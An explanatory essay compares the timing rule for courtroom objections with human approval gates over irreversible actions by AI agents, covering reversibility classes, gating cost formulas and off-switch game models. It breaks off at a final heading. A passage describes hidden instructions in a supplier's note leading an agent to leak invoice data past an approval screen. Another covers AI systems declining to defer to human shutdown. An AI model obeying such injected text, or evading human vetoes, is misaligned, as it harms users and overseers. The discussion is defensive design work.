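# The timing rule for courtroom objections as a model for human vetoes over irreversible actions by AI agents

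## The rule that an objection must come before the answer

Under the contemporaneous-objection rule in American trials, a lawyer who believes the other side is about to put improper evidence before the jury must object, normally after the question and before the witness answers. A lawyer who waits for the answer usually loses the right to complain about it on appeal. Designers of AI agents face a similar timing problem. These agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by acting in other systems as well as writing text. They may delete files, make payments, send messages or disclose records, and some of these actions can't be undone. A person who is supposed to stop such an action has to object before it takes effect, and somebody has to decide beforehand what the person's silence means. American courts have worked on both problems for more than a century, but for witnesses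 and juries, so the comparison is an analogy with no legal force, and it fails at some important points.

### One question, asked twice

Suppose a cyclist sues a van driver over a collision. The cyclist's lawyer calls a shopkeeper who did not see the crash but spoke to a customer who did. "What did the customer tell you about the traffic light?" the lawyer asks. The van driver's lawyer says, "Objection, hearsay." The judge says, "Sustained," so the shopkeeper does not answer and the jury does not hear what the customer said. The cyclist's lawyer can then ask what the shopkeeper saw, or call the customer to testify.

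Now suppose the van driver's lawyer is looking for a document when the question comes. The shopkeeper answers, "She said the van went through on red." Two questions later, the lawyer stands up and objects. The judge says the objection is too late, and the answer stays in evidence.

The customer's remark is hearsay, which Young (2001), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Meserve*, defined as an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. If the cyclist's lawyer offered the remark only to explain why the shopkeeper ran into the street, it would not be hearsay, because the law allows statements offered to show their effect on the listener. In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment, effective December 1, 2026, that deals with earlier statements by a witness who testifies at the trial but does not change the basic definition.

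### What Rule 103(a)(1) requires

Rule 103(a)(1) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) governs these objections in federal courts. A party may claim error in a ruling that admits evidence only if the error affects one of its substantial rights and it "timely objects or moves to strike" on the record. It must also state the specific ground on the record, unless the ground was apparent from the context. A motion to strike is a request that the judge remove an answer already given.

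"On the record" means that the objection must appear in the transcript, since an appeal court has little else to go by. The objection must also state a specific ground. According to the textbook section *Objections*, "Objection, hearsay" is enough, but "I object" is not, and neither is the old formula "incompetent, irrelevant, and immaterial," which covers almost every rule of evidence at once. Naming the wrong ground is generally no better than naming none. For example, someone who objected at trial that evidence was irrelevant cannot argue on appeal that it was hearsay.

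Once a judge definitively overrules an objection, Rule 103(b) preserves the complaint without a new objection. Many courts also recognize a "continuing objection" that covers later questions on the same subject. But *Objections* reports that one court refused to let a continuing objection protect private conversations between spouses, because the protection depended on the circumstances of each conversation, such as whether a third person was in the room.

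Rule 103 does not define "timely," so courts have had to. Young describes an objection as timely if the lawyer makes it as soon as the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, the ground for it, a standard that goes back to a code of evidence the scholar John Henry Wigmore published in 1942. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2025) lists fixed deadlines for other objections at trial. A complaint about jury selection, for instance, is due before the jurors take their oath. An objection to evidence is due at the earliest possible opportunity after the ground becomes apparent. The ground for objecting to an improper question is usually apparent once the question is asked, which leads to the familiar form of the rule, that the lawyer must object before the answer.

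### What a late objector loses

Failing to object in time hurts the van driver in the example in two ways. First, the customer's remark is now evidence like any other. The jury may weigh it, the judge may consider it when deciding whether the cyclist's case is strong enough to go to the jury, and an appeal court may consider it when deciding whether there was enough evidence for the verdict. Second, the driver has little chance of overturning the ruling on appeal, because only a plain error, meaning an obvious and serious mistake, would now be grounds for reversing it.

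The jazz drummer Max Roach lost a case this way. Werner Uehlinger, a record maker, had released a festival performance by Roach and the saxophonist Archie Shepp under a contract in which Roach vouched that he had full authority to grant the rights. Shepp sued Uehlinger, who settled for $7,500 and then sought the money from Roach. The case turned largely on whether Shepp had given Roach that authority, and much of Uehlinger's evidence that Shepp had not was hearsay. Shepp's lawyer testified and read out a settlement agreement in which Shepp denied authorizing Roach, and several letters repeated what Shepp had supposedly told people. Roach's lawyer did not object to this evidence until the second day of the three-day trial, a day after it had come in. In *Shepp v. Uehlinger*, Breyer (1985) held that this was too late and that the jury was free to rest its verdict on the hearsay, which left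 Roach owing about $8,000.

Roach also relied on some older New York decisions, which held that hearsay alone could not support a decision without at least a residue of better evidence. Breyer answered that this doctrine came from administrative hearings, where lawyers have no general right to object to hearsay, and that he knew of no court that had applied it where they did have that right. The hearsay counted fully against Roach because his lawyer had had a real chance to keep it out, and that condition matters for any system that penalizes silence.

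### Forfeiture and waiver

Courts would now say that Roach's lawyer forfeited the objection by waiting. In *United States v. Olano* (1993), Justice O'Connor, writing for the Supreme Court, distinguished forfeiture, the failure to assert a right in time, from waiver, the "intentional relinquishment or abandonment of a known right." The Court needed the distinction because the trial judge had let two alternate jurors sit in on deliberations, against the rules, and none of the defendants had objected.

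A defendant who waives a right leaves no error to correct, so someone who validly pleads guilty cannot complain afterwards of not having had a trial. If the defendant only forfeits the right, the error remains, and an appeal court has a narrow power to correct it. The defendants in *Olano* could ask for that correction but did not get it, because they could not show that the alternate jurors had influenced the verdict.

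Forfeiture does not depend on what the silent person was thinking. Westen stressed in *Away from Waiver* (1977) that a defendant can forfeit a defense without ever making a deliberate, informed decision to give it up, and even if every chance to assert it carried some disadvantage. So the lawyer who was hunting for a document is in the same position as one who heard the question and gambled on the answer. Many courts call a late objection "waived" when they mean forfeited. Roach's lawyer forfeited objections to some of the hearsay by saying nothing, and came much closer to waiver when he told the judge outright that he had no objection to several of the documents.

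### How strict courts are

Some decisions seem to treat any objection made after the answer as too late. In *State v. Rhys*, an older state case, the prosecutor asked the defendant whether it had been part of the job to deliver certain checks to the people named on them. The defense lawyer objected only after the defendant said yes. The appeal court upheld the trial judge's refusal of the objection, because counsel cannot wait for the answer and object if it turns out to be damaging. *Bell v. State*, a Texas decision from 1954, went further. The trial judge had agreed that the question was improper and had told the jury to disregard the answer. The defense still could not have the trial declared void, because a lawyer may not let an objectionable question pass and speculate on what the witness will say.

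Courts are less likely to accept an objection that comes more than an answer or two late. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Rowland F. Zerba, Jr* (1994), the defense lawyer let one witness testify about marijuana, then objected when the prosecution later asked a police officer and a chemist related questions. The court treated the objection as late because a witness had already answered questions on the subject. An American Bar Association article cites a federal trial in which the judge rejected objections that the defense had saved for the next recess or the following day.

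Other courts have excused lawyers who objected after the answer. In *Government of the Virgin Islands v. Alan Archibald* (Cowen, 1993), a prosecutor asked how the witness knew the defendant. The question looked harmless, but the reply and the answers to a few short follow-up questions revealed that the defendant had committed another crime. The defense lawyer objected only afterward, at a bench conference the prosecutor had requested. Cowen held the objection timely because nobody could reasonably have foreseen the answer, the delay was brief, and it had neither harmed the prosecution nor made the problem harder for the trial judge to fix. The appeal court ordered a new trial.

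In *Meserve*, an armed robbery case, the prosecutor was questioning the defendant's brother about his criminal record. The defense lawyer did not object to general questions about convictions, but did object on hearing that one was for disorderly conduct and dated from 1979. On appeal, the government argued that the objection came too late. Young called that position untenable. A lawyer does not have to anticipate where a line of questions is going. The principle that an objection should come between question and answer is also flexible in the "heat of a hotly contested criminal trial," a phrase from an earlier decision.

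These cases conflict less than they seem to. In *Rhys* and *Bell*, the problem was apparent from the question. In *Archibald* it was not, and in *Meserve* it became apparent only partway through the questioning. Under the working rule in Indiana University's teaching guide *Making and Meeting Objections*, a lawyer must object to a question that clearly calls for inadmissible evidence, and can move to strike the answer only if nobody could have anticipated it. In its *Opinion on Remand* in *Grant v. State* (2011), a Texas appeals court likewise considered whether the lawyer could show a legitimate reason for the delay.

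A late objection is also excused if the witness answers before the lawyer has had a chance to speak. Even the court in *Rhys* accepted this, though it saw no sign that this had happened in the case before it. According to the American Bar Association article, a court today is extraordinarily unlikely to reject an objection just because the witness blurted out the answer. The decisions do not set the number of seconds a lawyer gets, which is a matter of judgment.

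### Why courts insist on it

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the fullest modern statement of the reasons in *Puckett v. United States* (2009), a case about a plea agreement rather than witness testimony. James Puckett pleaded guilty to armed bank robbery. In exchange, the government agreed that he had accepted responsibility for the crime and qualified for a lower sentencing range. The reduction would have lowered the bottom of the range for the robbery from 262 months to 188. Before sentencing, Puckett helped someone else try to defraud the Postal Service, and the prosecutor then opposed the reduction, which broke the agreement. Puckett's lawyer argued for the reduction but did not object that the government was breaking its promise. Puckett first raised that point on appeal.

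Puckett lost. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion gave a practical reason for requiring the objection at trial. The trial judge is usually best placed to find the facts and settle the dispute, and can often correct a procedural mistake before it affects the result. An appeal court hears the matter much later and has to use more drastic remedies, such as reversing the judgment or ordering a new trial. It would also have many mistakes to deal with. The opinion quotes another judge's remark that "errors are a constant in the trial process," that most of them matter little, and that it would be fatal for appeal courts to reverse routinely because of errors that nobody had objected to at trial.

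Puckett's lawyers replied that an objection would have been futile in his case because the judge had already heard the prosecutor oppose the reduction and could not unhear it. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. A prosecutor who has simply forgotten a promise may keep it when reminded. If the government denies breaking the agreement, the trial judge can hear the dispute and create a record of the facts. If the damage can't be undone, the judge can still let the defendant withdraw the plea, or send the sentencing to a different judge, without the delay and expense of a full appeal. An objection made after the harm can therefore still be worth making if it comes quickly and somebody has the power to act on it.

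In *Meserve*, the prosecutor asked a defense witness about a theft conviction more than twenty years old. Convictions that old are normally inadmissible, but a judge may allow one if its value as evidence substantially outweighs the harm. Because the defense did not object, the trial judge never weighed the two. The appeals court therefore lacked a finding that the defense needed, and it could not say that the question had been plainly wrong.

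The other reason given in *Puckett* is that, without the rule, a lawyer could notice an error, say nothing, and raise it only if the case ended badly, a tactic known as sandbagging. How often this happens is disputed, and the issue split the Supreme Court four years later in *Henderson v. United States* (2013). The Court had to decide whether an appeal court may correct a forfeited error when the law was unsettled at trial and became clear only afterwards. Opponents of that power feared that lawyers would hold objections back in the hope that the law would change in their favor. Breyer, by now a Supreme Court justice, wrote for the majority that such a lawyer is probably imaginary: "like the unicorn, he finds his home in the imagination."

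The Champion, the magazine of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, strongly agreed. Its column argued that a lawyer has the best chance of persuading the trial judge when the law is unsettled, and that it would be absurd to give up that chance for the slim prospects of plain-error review. The column pointed to *Calhoun v. United States*, a drug case from the same month. A prosecutor had asked the defendant whether he hadn't realized from the presence of African-Americans, Hispanics and a bag of money that a drug deal was going on. Justice Sonia Sotomayor condemned the question in strong terms but agreed that the Court should not take the case. The defense had not objected at trial, so under the plain-error test it would have had to show that the question changed the outcome.

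Scalia, dissenting in *Henderson*, wrote that when the jury is certain to convict anyway, it makes "entire sense" for a lawyer to keep quiet about a judge's error, since that error may later get the conviction overturned. Neither side offered a count of such cases. The defense bar's argument seems stronger for ordinary trials, where winning in front of the jury matters far more than saving an issue for appeal, while Scalia's covers a narrow group of hopeless ones. A more modest temptation than this kind of sandbagging is to wait a few seconds, or a day, to see how bad the answer is. A lawyer who does so risks almost nothing if the rule is lax. Breyer, who was so doubtful in 2013, had himself worried in the Roach case about a lawyer who waits for other evidence to come in, assesses its impact and then objects.

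Lawyers also choose to stay silent for reasons other than sandbagging. An objection can draw the jury's attention to the evidence it was meant to keep out, and too many objections irritate jurors. The evidence may also be coming in anyway through another witness. Indiana University's guide lists all of these as grounds for not objecting. The judge cannot tell by watching whether a lawyer chose not to object or was not listening, and the rule makes it unnecessary to find out. Even if sandbagging almost never happened, the case for fixing mistakes early, when they are easier to correct, would be just as strong.

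### From the witness to the agent

An AI agent works through tool calls, which are individual actions it requests, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. Many tool calls are harmless, and people can reverse many of the harmful ones. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with the means available without excessive expense or effort. The same action may therefore be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. For example, deleting a folder is a nuisance if there is a backup but may be a disaster if there is none.

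A veto point is a place in the agent's work where a person can stop an action before it takes effect. It can be an approval gate, where the action waits until a person approves it, or a veto window, where the action goes ahead unless a person objects in time.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a company server, and the agent asks to run a command that would erase a folder of old contracts with no backup. The manager is at lunch and doesn't reply for an hour. With a ten-minute veto window, the agent runs the command once the ten minutes are up, and the contracts are gone when the manager comes back. An approval gate would save the contracts, but the agent would sit idle for the hour.

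The courtroom works like the veto window. Unless someone objects after a question is asked, the witness answers and the jury may use the answer. An approval gate does the reverse and treats silence as refusal. A trial run that way would be very slow, because every witness would have to wait after each question until the opposing lawyer said "no objection." Courts can let silence admit the evidence because most questions are proper, most errors do little damage, and a judge or an appeal court has at least some means of repairing errors afterwards. An irreversible action by definition can't be repaired, so the argument for making silence block it is stronger.

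The reasons in *Puckett* apply unevenly to AI agents. Stopping a mistake before it has consequences matters even more when no appeal court can restore the deleted contracts. Sandbagging is mostly not a concern, because an office manager gains nothing by watching an agent destroy the company's files in order to complain later, unless somebody else will pay for the loss. A designer who copied the courtroom's penalty for silence would therefore be copying a rule meant partly to prevent something the manager has little reason to do.

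The distinction between forfeiture and waiver is more useful. A manager who reads the request and approves it has done something like waiving an objection, at least if the request made clear what was about to happen. A manager who lets a veto window run out has at most forfeited one, perhaps without ever seeing the request. The agent's log may show the same action in both cases, but only the approval is evidence that anybody made a decision. If the agent must wait for approval before acting, a manager who doesn't respond keeps the right to object.

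Courtroom objections and human vetoes also differ in who decides. A trial lawyer who objects is only asking for a ruling. The other side may respond, and a judge who finds the objection baseless will overrule it and let the witness speak. At a simple veto point, the person who objects also makes the ruling, needs no grounds, and hears no argument from the other side. A refusal is therefore quick and final, but nobody corrects an unfounded one, and a tired or hurried person's approval is just as final. Inattention is still a problem with an approval gate, because it causes delay. An agent that needed approval for every tool call would get nothing done while the manager was away.

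## Choosing which actions to hold for a person

An agent can't wait for approval of every tool call, so its designer has to choose which actions to hold. American courts face a similar choice in depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. Normally no judge is in the room to rule on objections, so the rules of procedure have to settle in advance which questions the witness must answer at once and which can wait for a ruling.

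### Most objections do not stop the answer

Suppose the cyclist's lawyer takes the van driver's deposition and asks about the driver's divorce. The driver's lawyer objects that the divorce is irrelevant. Under Rule 30(c)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the objection goes on the record and the driver answers anyway. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 30. Depositions by Oral Examination*, which follows the general federal rule, states that "the testimony is taken subject to any objection." A judge can decide months later whether the jury will hear about the divorce, because no juror will have read the transcript by then.

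A lawyer may tell the witness not to answer only to preserve a privilege, to enforce a limit the court has ordered, or to ask the judge to stop or restrict a deposition that the other side is conducting in bad faith or abusively. A privilege is a right to keep certain information out of a case, such as what a client told a lawyer in confidence. If the driver had to repeat such a conversation, a judge could still keep it from the jury, but the cyclist's lawyer would already know what was said and could plan the case around it.

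Under Rule 32(d)(3), a lawyer who doesn't object during a deposition loses the objection only if the problem could have been fixed on the spot. No rewording would make the divorce relevant, so the driver's lawyer can stay silent at the deposition and still object at trial. The U.S. Court of International Trade's rule also preserves objections to relevance unless the ground "might have been corrected at that time." But if the cyclist's lawyer asks a friendly eyewitness, "The van ran the red light, didn't it?", a prompt objection would let the lawyer ask what color the light was instead. A lawyer who doesn't object to the form of a question during the deposition therefore loses that objection. The rule's full wording, reprinted in Esquire Solutions' *When Mere Objections Are Not Enough*, also treats objections to the oath, the conduct of the parties and other correctable defects as "waived,"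 meaning forfeited.

According to *Objections*, part of a handbook for lawyers in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, a lawyer who improperly tells a witness not to answer may face sanctions, including having to pay the other side's expenses.

### The magazines in *Maness v. Meyers*

The U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1975 why some disclosures should wait. Two years earlier, a court in Temple, Texas, had convicted a newsstand operator, Michael McKelva, of selling seven obscene magazines. Six days later, McKelva was ordered to bring 52 more magazines to a civil hearing on the city's request for an injunction against their sale. His lawyer, Maness, conceded that they were the same kind as the first seven. Because handing them over might lead to another prosecution, Maness advised McKelva to refuse under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate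 themselves. The trial judge rejected the argument and held both men in contempt.

The city's lawyer thought McKelva could safely comply because, if he were prosecuted over the magazines, he could ask the criminal court to suppress them (keep them out of evidence). In *Maness v. Meyers*, Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, found this inadequate. No one could cite a Texas statute or decision that guaranteed suppression, and McKelva had not been given immunity. By the time he could ask for suppression, he would already have given up the protection he was claiming.

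Burger accepted that people must normally obey a court order and appeal afterwards, because the harm from a judge's mistake can usually be repaired. An order to reveal information can be an exception, since appeal courts cannot always "unring the bell." The Court threw out the penalty against Maness, by then a $500 fine.

Justice Byron White agreed with the result but thought that McKelva did have a later remedy. He reasoned that if a court overrules a Fifth Amendment objection and forces a witness to answer, the Constitution already bars prosecutors from using the answer or anything they learn from it, so a witness who knew that would have no reason to refuse. White sided with Maness because nobody had made this protection clear to him or his client. Burger also wrote that formal immunity would have made it a different case. In both views, whether McKelva could safely hand over the magazines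 depended on the protection in place beforehand.

Designers should require a person to review an action before the agent takes it if no later review could repair the harm. In court, a witness who refuses an order risks punishment if the appeal fails, which discourages weak claims. That deterrent doesn't carry over to vetoes of agents, because an office manager who refuses an agent's harmless request loses only the time and the work.

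### Sorting an agent's actions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). An action is fully restorable, or R1, only if the earlier state was saved in full, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. After an R2 action, the earlier state cannot be restored exactly, but a known further step produces an acceptable equivalent with limited effort or expense. Recovery from an R3 action takes another person, an outside process or open-ended effort. R4 covers disclosures and destruction that nothing can reverse or make up for.

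Their suggested policy lets the agent perform R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it notifies the user. The agent should ask about R2 actions unless they fit a budget the user has approved, ask about every R3 action, and never take an R4 action on its own. These criteria place twelve common actions roughly as follows, assuming an office agent with ordinary permissions. Some placings would change in another setting.

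| Action | Who can undo it | At what cost | Until when | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Nobody needs to | None | No limit | R0 |
| Edit a file whose earlier versions are saved | The agent or the user | Seconds | Until somebody builds on the edit | R1 |
| Create a database table | The agent or the user | Minutes, and perhaps a harmless leftover | Until somebody adds data to it | R2 |
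| Book a refundable hotel room | The user | Any cancellation fee | The cancellation deadline | R2 |
| Submit a large computing job | The user, by canceling the rest | The computing time already used | Until the job ends | R2 |
| Remove a colleague's access | An administrator | The colleague's lost working time | Any time, but the lost time stays lost | R3 |
| Pay a supplier by bank transfer | The supplier, by returning the money | Time, fees, perhaps the whole sum | Until the supplier refuses or has spent it | R3 |
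| Delete a storage volume that has a separate backup | An administrator | Hours of downtime and any work newer than the backup | Until the backup expires | R3 |
| Delete a storage volume that has no backup | Nobody, reliably | All the data | Too late at once | R4 |
| Email a customer | Nobody; the sender can only send a correction | Whatever the customer does with the message | Until the message leaves the mail system | R4 |
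| Publish a web page | The owner can remove the page but not readers' copies | Whatever readers learned from it | Until somebody reads it | R4 |
| Disclose a password | The owner can change it but not reverse its misuse | A new password and any damage done | Until somebody uses it | R4 |

Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless. In White's view, immunity would have worked in a similar way, by stopping prosecutors from using any magazines McKelva handed over. No similar step helps once a medical record has leaked.

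Reversibility alone isn't enough to decide which actions to hold. Sending a customer the office's opening hours is as irreversible as sending them the payroll. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) therefore recommends classifying actions by impact as well. In its scheme, fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest.

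Even sorting by reversibility takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools and put 333 of them in R0 and 115 in R4. When Sufi then rated 148 of the tools with an AI model's help, only 75 ratings matched the original label, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. The disagreements were partly about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. A cautious default helps here, and their system has one, treating as irreversible any tool call it does not recognize.

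### The same command in different settings

A backup makes a deleted volume recoverable only if it is stored separately, because a backup on the same volume is deleted with it. Waghmare and Sufi found that whether an unsaved draft can be recovered after its browser tab is closed also depends on the browser and the type of editor. In the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box, but in Safari it did not. None of the three browsers recovered a draft from an editor with formatting.

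Undoing an action can also do damage. In another of their experiments, an agent edited one paragraph of a file and somebody else later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A more careful method compared the saved copy with both edits and removed only the agent's. If both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. A reversible action can therefore become irreversible once somebody builds on it.

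The person who receives an approval request may see none of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, lists 31 in which the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. A designer who uses command names to decide which actions to hold will therefore misclassify many of them. A lawyer at a deposition has an easier task, because the wording of a question about a client's confidential conversation with counsel usually reveals the problem.

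Making an action reversible is sometimes better than asking a person about it. An agent can save a copy of a file before changing it, which turns a risky edit into an R1 action. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that the copy exists before the edit goes ahead; otherwise, the stricter class applies. Saving a copy does not make a disclosure reversible, though.

### Reversible steps that add up

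Suppose the office manager's agent cuts how long the company keeps its backups from ninety days to one. Anyone can change that setting back. The agent then deletes the folder of old contracts, which is still in the latest backup. Two days later that backup has expired and the contracts are gone, although each step was reversible when the agent took it.

Permitted steps can also lead to a forbidden disclosure. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would have to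 know how the agent built the file to see what is wrong.

Hossain and colleagues dealt with this by tracking which data went into each file and checking the result against the user's original instructions. In tests, their monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was used to block actions, it cut the share of runs with a harmful effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

Waghmare and Sufi tried a cruder rule. Once an agent has read any data, their gate treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless all its destinations are on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs that included 29 successful attacks with an identifiable harmful action. The gate would have held that action for approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule based only on whether a call reads or writes. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have made 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895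 for the read/write rule. All 11 extra catches came from counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

Payments need a running total for the same reason. With a limit of $20 per payment, an agent can still spend $20,000 by making a thousand payments. A budget for the whole task makes the agent stop and ask once its total spending reaches that budget.

### Where current systems draw the line

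*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several agent products, which differ widely in what they hold. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in its default mode, and Google's Gemini CLI, in a restricted mode, ask a person about every action. OpenAI's Codex asks when it needs to go beyond its sandbox, the closed-off part of the computer where it works. Other products check commands against a list of dangerous patterns, and Microsoft's Agent Framework can have the agent ask when its own confidence is low.

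*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes PegasusAI Studio, a system for scientists who share large computing systems. Whether its agent must ask the user before acting depends mainly on where it will act. The agent may read freely and may edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to its own settings there could loosen its permissions. The user must always confirm before the agent submits a workflow (a series of computing jobs), even if they have turned off confirmation for routine commands.

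The Pegasus rule holds back some actions that are not strictly irreversible, such as submitting a workflow, which the user can later cancel. There is still a good case for the rule, because submitted jobs run under the user's name and use shared computing time. The exemption for the user's own folders is more doubtful, because an agent could overwrite the only copy of a dataset there without asking. Thareja and colleagues want evidence that the agent can do a task, such as resubmitting a workflow after a repair, reliably and without correction before they let it do that task unattended.

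*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, sorts actions by type. Reading needs no approval, and a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean more than one reviewer. AWS also advises using fixed rules to sort the actions. A language model that reads the same malicious text as the agent might be tricked into labeling a dangerous action low-risk.

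*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses criteria that a trial lawyer would recognize. A person should decide whether to allow an action if it is irreversible and has a high impact, if an essential detail is missing, or if the authority for it is "hearsay." For instance, if an agent reads in an email that the finance director has approved a payment, the email is its only evidence of the approval.

### When a gate is worth its cost

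Knowing that an action belongs to a class such as R4 is not enough to decide whether to ask about it. The usual method is to compare the value of the answer with the burden of getting it, which *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) describes as "value of information."

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, d the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one, and L the loss that nobody can recover afterwards. Without a gate, the expected loss is p × L. With a gate, the harmful actions that the reviewer misses still go through, so the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L. The gate therefore saves p × d × L on average. Against that, the designer has to count the cost of asking and the cost of wrong refusals, which is the chance of refusing a harmless action times what the refusal costs. The action is worth holding if

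p × d × L > cost of asking + expected cost of wrong refusals.

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001) and that the reviewer catches 13.6% of the harmful ones (d = 0.136). If a harmful action would permanently destroy $500,000 worth of data, the gate saves an average of 0.001 × 0.136 × $500,000 = $68 each time the agent asks. If the most anyone could lose is $20, the gate saves about a quarter of a cent.

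Human review also costs fairly little. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, using four approval screens. The median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the screen, and the volunteers refused between 8% and 14% of the harmless requests. If a reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour, a 30-second decision costs 50 cents. If the reviewer refuses one harmless request in ten and each wrong refusal causes $5 of extra work, that adds an average of 50 cents per harmless request. At this assumed total of $1, the $68 gate is clearly worthwhile and the other is not.

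On the same assumptions, a gate breaks even when the unrecoverable loss is about $7,350. If the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions, the figure falls to $2,000. The volunteers in the experiment caught between 45% and 76% of the unsafe requests. Under the formula, fewer gates are justified when the reviewer is poor, so the designer has to protect the ungated actions in other ways, such as with backups or an outright ban.

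A backup lowers L. If an administrator could restore the $500,000 worth of data with $2,000 of work, the gate would save only about 27 cents and would no longer be worth $1. This result matches the deposition rules, which let the witness answer when a judge can deal with the answer later.

The hardest number to find is p, because nobody has good statistics on how often a particular agent will wrongly delete a particular database. In the example, though, the $500,000 gate would still save $6.80 if p were ten times smaller. A rough estimate is often enough, since the losses vary much more than the costs of asking. An estimate is less useful for harms without an agreed price, such as the exposure of somebody's medical history, and a designer may reasonably hold every action that could cause one.

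The formula also treats each request separately, but every additional request can make the reviewer less careful with the others. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking, some because the alternative was hundreds of requests in a session. A gate that barely passes the test on its own may therefore do harm overall once its effect on other reviews is counted. A designer who can include only a few requests should use them for the actions with the highest p × d × L.

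Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls that other companies' software had made through its models, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made a thousand calls would need approval for eight. If each review took 30 seconds, the reviewer would spend four minutes on those eight, compared with more than eight hours on all thousand. Anthropic's own model, Claude, judged each call in isolation, so the 0.8% would not include harm that builds up over several steps. About half of the calls were for software engineering, and agents that handle payments or correspondence probably take irreversible actions more often.

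Even a reversible mistake can justify a pause if it would waste enough work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) weighs the time spent checking each step against the time spent finding an early error at the end and redoing everything after it. When the agent was accurate, users were happy to check less often. One participant would rather have done the work alone than check every step.

### When it pays to defer to a person

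*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of the same trade-off. A robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human always judges correctly, the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains if it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad.

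Suppose the robot believes an action has a 90% chance of being worth $10 to the human and a 10% chance of costing them $50. Acting at once is worth $4 on average. A human who approves only good actions raises that to $9. But a human who stops 30% of the bad actions and also refuses 20% of the good ones lowers it to $3.70, so the robot would do better not to ask. If asking is free, the gate formula gives the same 30-cent loss, because the human's review saves $1.50 on bad actions and loses $1.80 on good ones.

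Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. A robot has more reason to defer when it is less sure what the human wants, and less reason when the human makes more mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the choice of whether to defer in terms of the agent's confidence in its own decision and in the human's. The model assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human. Designers cannot take that for granted, which is a reason to build the gate outside the agent rather than let the agent decide when to ask.

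A person with sound judgment may still decide badly if they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human. The user who sees only a request to send a report to the auditor also has only partial information. AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences along with the proposed action.

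## Setting when the chance to object begins and ends

A trial lawyer may have only a second or two to object between the question and the answer. That is usually enough, because the lawyer can tell from the question what is coming, the witness stops when somebody objects, and the judge rules before questioning continues. An AI agent gives warning of an action, stops when someone objects, and waits for a decision only if its designer builds in those steps. Without them, a person with an hour to respond may be less able to stop a bad action than a lawyer with a second to object.

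### How a question warns the other side

As in *Rhys*, a lawyer who gets this warning must object before the witness answers. Hale (1949), in *Hix v. Wirt*, applied the same rule to a Texas collision case. A lawyer asked a witness whether two highway patrolmen had shown him certain marks on the road, and the other side objected only after the witness said no.

Sometimes a question gives no warning that the answer will be objectionable. In *Beall v. Ditmore* (1993), a case before the Court of Appeals of Texas, Keith Ditmore had sued Kellie Beall for $500,000 over a car accident. Beall's lawyer asked Ditmore how he had arrived at that figure. Ditmore replied, "that's what your policy stated," which told the jury that Beall was insured. Mentioning a defendant's insurance to a Texas jury is normally an error. The majority held that nothing in the question suggested this answer, so the lawyer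 did not have to object until after hearing it.

Justice Koehler disagreed, partly because Beall's lawyer knew that the policy limit was $500,000 and should have seen the answer coming. How much warning a question gives therefore depends on what the listener already knows, and the same is true of an agent's request. A request to delete a folder on a server will alarm an administrator who knows that the server has no backup, but it may look like routine tidying to an office manager who doesn't know.

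The lawyer must also get a ruling, which settles for both sides whether the witness may answer. Under the Texas rule that the court applied in *Beall*, an objection preserves an issue for appeal only if the judge rules on it, or if the judge refuses to rule and the lawyer objects to the refusal.

### What the agent has to do instead

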